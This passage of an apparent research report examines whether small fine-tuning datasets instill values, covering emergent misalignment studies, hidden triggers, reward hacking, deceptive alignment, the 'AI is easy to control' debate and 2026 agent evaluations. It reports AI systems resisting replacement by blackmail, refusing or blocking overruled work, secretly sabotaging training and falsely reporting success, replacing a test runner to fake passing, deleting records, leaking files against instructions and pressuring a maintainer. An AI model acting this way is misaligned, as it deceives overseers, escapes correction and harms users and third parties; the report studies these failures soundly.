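Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge stayed fragile. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements using the model's internal states. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods that were caught, since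 a classifier may pick up some other trace of the training.

Slocum and colleagues did not test beliefs about what is right or wrong. If values behave like facts, those that fit what a model learned from human writing should take hold more deeply than unusual ones. The generality criterion is easy to apply to values, because they should also extend to unfamiliar topics. Robustness is harder to apply. A model should stay honest when a user tries to argue it out of telling the truth, but developers also want it to accept legitimate correction. The internal criterion is the hardest to apply, because researchers can train a classifier on statements known to be true but have no comparable set of values that a model is known to hold.

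The criteria also don't test whether a model keeps to a belief when doing so means giving something up, since a model gives up nothing by believing that ovens should be hotter. The model that Baines and colleagues trained to assign voyages fairly could have passed a test of what it believed about its charter, even after it had begun to abandon the charter when fairness required a sacrifice.

A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of how deep the change goes. Kutasov and colleagues print what Claude wrote when it could use an executive's affair to stop its own replacement. Before the advice training, it called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and chose it because its assigned goal mattered more. Afterwards, it considered five options, including raising concerns with management, and accepted the replacement because the company had made the decision legitimately. The training had changed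 the considerations it weighed as well as its final choice. But a model doesn't always act on its written reasoning, as the voyage experiments also showed. A test of depth therefore has to compare the reasoning with what the model does, preferably after further training and in situations where following the value requires a sacrifice.

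## Small datasets that instill bad values

In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a well-behaved assistant on a few thousand examples of one kind of bad work, such as insecure code, can make it recommend crimes and say it wants to rule over people. They called this emergent misalignment. If bad values take no more examples to instill than good ones, the success of small alignment datasets is not evidence that models lean towards human values.

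### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, discovered the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, each paired with code that had a security flaw. The data did not label the code as insecure. When they asked the trained model for ratings out of 100, it rated the security of its code 15 and its own alignment 40.

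The low second score led the researchers to try questions unrelated to code. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the fine-tuned model suggested poisoning him. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of such questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less affected than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed the effect only when asked for code.

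Most of the model's answers were still acceptable, and it refused to give a recipe for napalm. This makes it different from a model that has only lost its safety training. For comparison, models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often.

Two control datasets help explain the result. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes them as one of secure code and one of insecure code with a harmless educational reason for it. Neither made models broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone is not enough to produce the effect. It also matters what the code suggests about its author, and a programmer who plants a flaw without telling the customer is a worse person than one who writes a flawed program for a class.

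Betley and colleagues also got similar results without code, using lists of numbers such as 666 that have visibly bad associations, unlike the filtered numbers in the subliminal learning experiments. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on incorrect answers in any of these fields, but not after training on correct answers to the same questions. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training were about as susceptible as the ordinary one.

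### Petty cheating and old bird names

The bad behaviour in the training examples can be minor. *School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 dataset by Taylor and colleagues, has about a thousand examples of low-stakes tasks in which an assistant exploits the stated grading criterion instead of doing the work well. As Yudelson and Ivanov summarize in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models trained on it also cheated on new tasks, including more realistic ones where the cheating was more serious, and some, but not all, became misaligned in other ways.

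Yudelson and Ivanov got a different result when they used reinforcement learning to train two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success. But neither became broadly misaligned, although both did after supervised fine-tuning in the style of Betley and colleagues. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a character, though they acknowledge that their training may have been too weak. Reinforcement learning can cause broad misalignment, as OpenAI's researchers found when they rewarded a model for bad advice.

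Harmless examples can also change a model's character. In *Weird Generalization*, another 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since fallen out of use. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. For example, it claimed that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s but not in 1838, so it had learned the general period rather than the book's date. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues note in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that the effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

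Marks and colleagues describe another experiment from the same study, in which a model learned to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil one. The date is a small example of the hidden trigger that worried LIMA's critic, drawn from a story the model already knew.

### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

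A model trained on bad medical advice could have learned to give bad medical advice and nothing else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, tried to produce such a model. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work, so they added a penalty to the training objective. In outline, training then lowers

$$L_{\text{medical}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{other}}(\theta),$$

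where $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual error in predicting the bad medical answers, $D_{\text{other}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the original on other subjects, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. This did produce narrowly misaligned models. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary fine-tuning tends not to find it.

The researchers then compared the narrow and general solutions on three measures:

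- **Efficiency.** They measured how much each solution lowers the training error for a given size of change to the parameters. The general solution lowers it more.
- **Stability.** They disturbed each solution slightly and measured how much the training error rose. It rose less for the general solution.
- **Significance.** They measured how much a change of a given size alters the model's predictions on pretraining text. The general solution alters them more.

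General misalignment seems to be simpler for a pretrained model than narrow misalignment. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about medicine but behave well otherwise", if the model already has a concept of harmful advice. Soligo and colleagues made a 14-billion-parameter model misaligned by adding one list of 5,120 numbers to its internal activity. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' terms, a program that makes this model misbehave is short if it can use the model's weights, because otherwise it would have to define harm from scratch.

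Soligo and colleagues compare general with narrow misalignment, so their results don't show whether bad values are simpler than good ones. They also warn that their measures lack strong theoretical grounding, that they have not tested whether the measures predict how models will generalize, and that they ran no pretraining experiments.

Other studies disagree about how hard the general solution is to avoid. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) tested 29 learning schedules on one combination of model and subject, and none improved broad alignment while keeping training error similar or lower. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping early often helps. In one case, a model became misaligned after 40 steps of training on insecure code, while a copy stopped at step 8 had learned the task and stayed aligned.

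Ordinary data can dilute the effect too, though not reliably. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on mixtures of half bad advice and half ordinary chat, and only one became notably misaligned (18% of answers). *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) used a similar mixture on a different model, Qwen2.5-14B, and 28.5% of its coherent answers were misaligned.

### Choosing among characters

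Marks and colleagues offer an explanation for both the insecure code and the bird names. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many characters, or personas, and leaves it with a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example gives more weight to the characters who would have responded that way and less to the others, by the same Bayesian rule as in the choice between two values.

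Suppose a saboteur starts out a million times less likely than a careful assistant, but is ten times as likely to write each piece of insecure code. Six examples would then make the two equally likely. Real training changes a model more gradually, but the calculation shows how a small dataset could have a large effect without teaching the model anything new about sabotage. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, a careful assistant would write it too. The examples then favour neither character, which fits the result of the control experiment.

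The OpenAI team looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into separate features, on the model's activity while it processed pretraining text. Of the 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand whose activity had risen most in misaligned models, then strengthened or weakened each one to see its effect. The feature with the most control over misalignment normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

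Later work supports the idea that these characters come from pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of a model's internal activity before any fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates the features responsible and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

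Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far 822 user prompts were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The further away a prompt was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They found no such pattern when they instead prompted a model to play an evil character. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% even though the content stayed the same.

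These results are evidence against a model switching to a single evil character everywhere. Marks and colleagues don't claim that it does. They expect the Assistant's character to vary with context, but their account predicts less the more that character varies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested. The disagreement matters less for the small-data argument than it might seem, because on both accounts the effect of the examples depends on how the model already represents them.

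### How few good examples restore good behaviour

Good examples can reverse the effect quickly. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. After these roughly 140 examples (the paper gives the number as 120), the misalignment rate was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. However, by the end of the experiment, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the health advice had mostly suppressed the broad misalignment and done less to correct the original fault.

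Epifano found that the content of the good examples matters. When he trained misaligned models further on either corrected medical answers or ordinary chat, the corrected answers reduced misalignment by 12.5 percentage points more for the same amount of training. Correcting bad data before fine-tuning also worked better than deleting it. Deleting half of the bad medical answers lowered the misalignment rate only from 28.5% to 26.3%, while correcting them lowered it to 14.1%. Epifano also cites work by Rao and colleagues in which apparently rapid recoveries largely disappeared once the researchers matched response length, so 140 examples may be too low an estimate.

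### Easily steered in either direction

If a thousand examples are enough to make one copy of a model helpful or another copy cheat, the small number shows that models are easy to steer. It isn't evidence that models tend towards human values, because the number would be just as small if they had no tendency at all. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that models seem to separate good things from bad without preferring either.

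These results don't fairly compare how many examples it takes to instill good and bad values. Six thousand bad examples produced misaligned answers only some of the time, while a hundred or so good ones almost eliminated them. But GPT-4o had already been through a commercial developer's full training, so the good examples were returning it to an earlier state. Huang and colleagues found the same drift back to normal in models they had trained to misbehave. A fair comparison would start from a base model and give copies of it equal numbers of good and bad examples.

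Hooker's remark probably goes too far, because base models do have leanings. The base models Kissane and colleagues tested refused about half of harmful requests before any assistant training. This is some evidence that base models tend to behave decently in the role of an assistant, but it comes from their behaviour without fine-tuning, not from the size of a fine-tuning dataset.

An optimist can reply that emergent misalignment is encouraging evidence about how models represent values. Training on bad medical advice could not make a model hostile to people in general unless the model connected many kinds of bad conduct. If "bad" is such a compact and general concept, "good" probably is too, and a few good examples should spread just as widely. The recovery after training on health advice fits this argument, as does the change in Claude's behaviour as an agent after training on a small set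 of advice conversations.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested the idea more directly. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to be helpful but gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned copies on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe responses to a single kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. On a benchmark that also covers weapons, cybercrime and misinformation, every copy's rate of harmful responses fell by about 56 percentage points or more. The copies also improved on kinds of request that the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

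This supports the optimist's view, with two reservations. A much larger model wrote the safe responses by revising unsafe ones to fit a written constitution, so the dataset's small size understates the work involved. And the benchmark consists of harmful requests, so a model could score well by learning to refuse anything alarming.

The same study also shows that there is more than one kind of good conduct to train for. It used four constitutions, three based on ethical theories and one on obedience to humans. Copies trained on consequentialist responses became more inclined to agree that outcomes decide what is right, while copies trained on duty-based responses became less inclined to. The examples apparently selected different moral characters, all much safer than the original model. These are stances, not yet values in the sense used here, but they suggest that a developer has to choose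 among several kinds of good conduct that a model has already learned.

Bad conduct also takes different forms. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Emergent misalignment is easy to notice because the model sounds openly villainous, and for that reason Soligo and colleagues consider it not very concerning. A general concept of villainy may help a developer prevent such conduct, but it would help less with failures that don't resemble villainy, such as the warm models' tendency to agree with users who were wrong.

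## Whether small datasets show that AI is easy to control

If a few thousand examples can push a model towards good or bad conduct, a developer who chooses the examples has considerable control over the model. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue much more broadly for control in "AI is easy to control" (2023), where they estimate the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Small datasets are relevant to one part of their argument, the claim that human values will be simple for AI systems to learn.

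### Control and values in the essay

Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) quotes many of the essay's arguments, most of which concern the tools developers have. Developers can inspect and adjust every parameter of a network, while parents must shape a child from outside through role models, rewards and punishments. Developers also decide what an AI sees, and can reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. If an AI were secretly planning to kill people, Pope and Belrose expect that gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the parameters in training) would remove the plan, because the circuitry behind it could be used to improve the model's performance instead.

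These arguments would be just as strong if alignment took ten million examples. Pope and Belrose make separate claims about values, in passages that Mikhail Samin (2023) quotes in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*. They argue that values cannot be very complex, because almost everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. Science, they say, can become far more complicated, since no single person has to learn all of it. They also argue that an AI that learns morality first will want to help keep itself moral as it grows more powerful.

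The argument from children has the same weakness as the small-data argument's second premise. Byrnes thinks children turn out kind mostly because evolution gave them innate drives to get on with others and fit into their culture. Evolution would then correspond to pretraining, and a few years of upbringing to LIMA's thousand examples. Samin imagines an alien child born caring about sorting pebbles. Rewards could teach it a human language, but it might still care about pebbles.

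Byrnes agrees that the innate drives are probably simple, perhaps hundreds of lines of pseudocode for the part that matters to AI safety, but asks, "Who cares if there's a simple solution, when we don't know what it is?" Preference data doesn't reveal these drives either. For example, the drive behind laughter may involve hormone levels and signals in the hypothalamus, while a reward model learns something closer to an adult's sense of humour.

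Whether AI is easy to control also depends on who is controlling it. Pope and Belrose count jailbreaks as a way of controlling AI, because they let users get the model to do what they want. Sam Marks, who later co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, objected in a comment on Byrnes's post that the developer wanted a model that would refuse regardless of the prompt. A successful jailbreak therefore means the developer has failed to control the model. A model that obeys whoever prompted it last is easy to control in one sense, but it doesn't have lasting values.

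### Counting the bits between honesty and deception

Another commenter on the post argued from the simplicity of values that very little data would separate an aligned model from a deceptively aligned one, which behaves well during training because doing so helps it pursue some other goal later. The commenter estimated that the two solutions differ in complexity by at most 1,000 bits, or 1,000 lines of code.

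A line of 40 plain characters takes 320 bits to store, so a thousand lines take about 320,000 bits before compression. The argument is strongest if the gap really is 1,000 bits or less.

Suppose a learner compares an honest hypothesis with a deceptive one, and halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the honest hypothesis takes $K$ more bits, it starts with odds of $2^{-K}$, a handicap of $K$ bits. By Bayes' rule, each response that is twice as likely under honesty as under deception removes one bit of the handicap. Responses that are equally likely under both hypotheses remove nothing, which is the problem of underdetermination again.

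When the two predict different responses, the handicap shrinks quickly. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. A correct label then favours honesty by nine to one, or 3.17 bits, and a wrong label counts against it by the same amount. The average gain per case is

$$0.9 \times 3.17 - 0.1 \times 3.17 \approx 2.5 \text{ bits}.$$

About 40 cases therefore overcome a handicap of 100 bits, and about 400 overcome 1,000 bits. With exactly 40 cases, honesty would still trail its rival more than a third of the time because too many labels happened to be wrong. With 50 cases, it would overcome the 100-bit handicap about 98% of the time. Replacing the one rival with a million equally simple ones would add only 20 bits, or eight cases, as long as every case separated honesty from all of them.

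The commenter is right that 1,000 bits is not much. A dataset the size of LIMA's could supply them if 400 of its examples separated the two hypotheses. But few ordinary examples do. An honest assistant and a deceptive one would give the same advice about removing a wine stain, for example. If one prompt in 10,000 separates the hypotheses, a dataset of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none, and finding 40 would take about 400,000 prompts.

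A developer who knows what to look for can write the training cases, as the automated researchers did for sycophancy. Deception is harder because a deceptive model behaves well whenever it thinks it is in training, so the only useful cases are those it mistakes for real opportunities to misbehave. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares expects a capable AI to have many ways of telling such cases from real opportunities. He also agrees with a friend that developers can't train an AI on examples of it destroying the world, because it would be too late after the first one.

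### When the labels are wrong for a reason

Correct labels can be as hard to get as the cases themselves. Marks describes an AI that knows users have a thumbs-up button and that pressing it produces a reward. As long as users press the button exactly when they are happy, the training data fits both the goal of making people happy and the goal of getting the button pressed. He thinks these goals may be about equally simple for an AI that understands the world well.

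The goals conflict when a user presses the button for a flattering answer that leaves them worse off. If the reward comes from the button, training rewards the wrong goal in every such case, so the errors are no longer a random 10%. If a share $e$ of the cases where the goals conflict has the wrong label, and the learner still assumes a 10% error rate, the average gain is $(1-2e)\times 3.17$ bits.

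| Separating cases with the wrong label | Average gain for the intended goal | Cases needed to overcome 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 bits | About 40 |
| 30% | 1.3 bits | About 80 |
| 50% | 0 bits | No number is enough |
| 100% | −3.2 bits | Each case makes it worse |

Marks argues that a model's initial leaning towards good values won't keep it aligned if the reward systematically favours looking good to evaluators over being good.

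A small dataset has an advantage in labelling, because experts could spend days on each of 50 cases, which would be impossible with a million. This helps with questions that experts can answer, but not with work that nobody can check.

The size of a gap in complexity doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. Byrnes answered the commenter with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Its reward is extremely simple, but the preferences it learns about positions contain millions of bits. Reversing the sign of the reward changes about one bit and produces a program that is very good at losing. The commenter thought brain-like systems would be more robust to such changes, but the example still shows that two almost equally simple targets can lead to opposite behaviour.

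Estimates of the complexity of values vary widely. In another forum discussion, one participant wondered how long a guide for alien zookeepers on keeping humans alive would have to be, and another answered that it would probably take kilobytes to megabytes. Samin, who is much more pessimistic about alignment, guesses that a description of human values would take less than a gigabyte. At 2.5 bits per case, even one megabyte would require more than three million cases.

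However, most of that information need not come from fine-tuning. The optimist in the zookeeper discussion expects a model to learn about values in pretraining with almost no extra effort, because people write about them so much, and concludes that a sample-efficient model could manage with little further data. What matters, then, is how many bits are still missing once the model's weights are available. The participant who proposed the guide doubts that knowledge is the bottleneck, and worries about making an AI's care for people stronger than the ambition and competitiveness it also learned from human text.

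### What would count as caring

Soares and Pope disagreed over the distinction between knowing values and caring about them, and commenters on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* discussed further what could settle the disagreement. One commenter told Pope that the examples in his essay involved making moral judgements and grasping moral rules, but not caring. Another asked what evidence of caring the sceptics would accept, short of a nearly complete account of a model's inner workings. This commenter pointed out that GPT-4 carries out requests as well as understanding them. When a stranger helps someone in need, people take it as some evidence that the stranger cares.

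The comparison is fair, but a stranger's help is good evidence of caring mainly because the stranger gives something up to provide it. A model that only pretends to care about its users would fix a spreadsheet as readily as one that does care. The improvement in Claude's conduct after training on advice is better evidence of caring than any amount of help with tasks like that, provided that Claude did not recognise the tests.

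One sceptic in the thread would accept a theoretical argument instead of a look inside the model. For example, natural selection explains why animals care about their offspring. But the sceptic added that selection keeps acting on animals, while a capable AI could change its own circumstances and the pressures on it.

Samin doubts that training would change a bad goal once a model is clever enough to hide it, because an AI with almost any goal can see that it needs a high score. Gradient descent would then improve the machinery that produces the score and leave the goal alone. Pope and Belrose expect training to change the goal, because secret planning uses circuitry that could otherwise improve performance. Byrnes observes that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it, although he suspects that the brain updates desires more crudely than gradient descent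 does. In the comments, Belrose asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to erase all secret desires.

This disagreement is about how training changes a network, so counting examples won't resolve it. If hidden goals reduce performance, training on ordinary data works against them even when a model with hidden goals behaves the same on that data as one without them. Otherwise, the developer again has to look for cases where the two would behave differently.

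In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith thinks that a model can know what honesty means without being motivated by it, but that a concept it acquires early is more likely to shape its motives. Evolution could not have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Language models grasp honesty early, which is a reason to expect the right goal to be at little or no disadvantage, though it doesn't establish that the model has adopted that goal.

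### Extrapolating to more capable systems

Even a model that cares about the right things in its current situation might not do so after it becomes more capable. Soares expects an AI to care about things that match what people want in narrow settings but not elsewhere. He compares this to humans, who invented birth control and ice cream once they were clever enough. They did so because they had never cared about spreading their genes as such, not because they misunderstood what spreads them. He adds that squirrels' failure to invent birth control is no evidence about what cleverer squirrels would do.

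Pope replied that evolution and machine learning work too differently for us to infer anything about one from the other. If he is right, pessimists can no longer cite evolution, their favourite precedent, but optimists still need evidence that good behaviour extends to new situations. Carlsmith thinks current models provide some. He complains that pessimists treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easy.

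Pope and Belrose also argue that control could extend to superhuman AI. They expect each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next, indefinitely. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Byrnes's post, thinks this works if each generation can ensure that the next is aligned in a strong sense. He does not think it works if people can only monitor the new AIs closely enough to get useful labour from them safely. Such AIs might behave well until they received a task too hard for humans to check, and then act against the humans.

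The strong version also requires very reliable handovers. If each of ten handovers independently has a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that all of them do is about 90%. Keeping the total risk to 1% would require each handover to have about a 99.9% chance. Experiments with a thousand examples provide no evidence about whether handovers are that reliable, and there will never be enough generations of AI to measure the success rate directly.

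### If future systems learn differently

Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to resemble brains more than today's language models do. They would learn continually from experience, and their desires would come from reinforcement. Resetting a system to repeat an experiment is less useful if reading the morning newspaper changes its parameters. He wants Pope and Belrose to disavow their essay if such brain-like systems are built. He also says that a pretrained language model imitates human text automatically, whereas people imitate only when they want to.

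Belrose denied that the case depends on language models. She wrote that it applies to any system if developers can directly adjust its network. She added that developers could include continual learning in their experiments by letting copies of the system learn in different environments and seeing what happens.

Her answer may successfully defend the arguments about developers' tools, but it does much less to defend the argument from small datasets, which depends on pretraining with human text. Developers could still adjust the parameters of a system that learned mainly from its own experience, but the system might not already have a concept of honesty that they could select with forty well-chosen examples.

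Byrnes also objects that even if alignment is technically easy, some people will build an AI that single-mindedly wants something, such as a cheaper solar cell or a military victory, because they want it themselves. Others, he argues, will do so out of curiosity or because they think AI deserves aspirations of its own. An easy alignment method helps only the developers who use it, though its ease should persuade more of them to.

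### How exact the values have to be

All these objections matter less if an AI's values can be somewhat wrong without disaster. Carlsmith wrote his essay partly in answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current methods will produce AIs with strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and create a world of almost no value to humans. Carlsmith accepts that nobody should want an AI to pursue slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it can. But he thinks developers should aim instead for an AI that follows instructions safely.

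Such an AI mainly needs a disposition to reject certain actions, such as deceiving its overseers or seizing power, whatever their consequences. It doesn't need to share human hopes for the distant future, and its reasons don't need to be very human. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier, which may process pictures in an alien way and fail on images designed to fool it, yet still be reliable enough for practical use.

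This helps the small-data argument because the target is easier. A refusal to take power should take fewer bits to specify than a complete account of human values, and a developer can list the main kinds of action it rules out. But the separating cases are no easier to find, because the refusal has to hold on every dangerous input the AI meets. An AI with even modest long-term aims might also look for the nearest harmful option that its scruples don't cover. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and adds that strange motives would make it harder to predict how an AI will apply its scruples in a new case. He hopes the approach will work for AIs that are just capable enough to help with safety research, but calls relying on it in smarter-than-human systems "extremely dangerous".

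### What agents did in 2026

Commercial models have had far more alignment training than any small dataset provides, and they still misbehave as agents. Lynch and colleagues put twelve of them in a staged AI company that was about to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected that this would leave the model unable to withdraw its consent, and the project leader overruled it. Gemini then secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so the training appeared to succeed but removed nothing, and reported a routine success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions.

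Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in one. The other ten models never intervened secretly in 200 runs, but in roughly a third of those runs they blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team.

Optimists can point out that most models were open about what they did, and that the researchers were looking for failures and adapted the scenario to some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lynch and colleagues also mention Anthropic's progress in reducing blackmail in the older tests. A pessimist can answer that 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%, and that models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Gemini said it suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, whereas the simplest picture of a deceptive model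 predicts less sabotage when the model suspects a test.

Gemini acted on a concern for consent that many people would understand, not on an alien goal. It lacked the disposition Carlsmith considers most important, which is to reject sabotage even for a cause it favours. More training in caring about others might not have helped, and could have made the conflict worse.

The results for GPT-5.5 are harder for either side to explain with a single value. In a second scenario, the founder of a failed company asks the model to send investors a figure for their final payout that hides $35,000 he has paid himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices and deleted the record of the payment, but refused to falsify the board's minutes. In another, it refused to send the notices. In a third, it sent them, found stronger evidence of fraud, and then, after the founder had told it to stop, passed information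 from his files to a lawyer and warned the investors. The model could evidently recognise the fraud, but its response varied between runs.

Lynch and colleagues also describe such conduct outside simulations. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.
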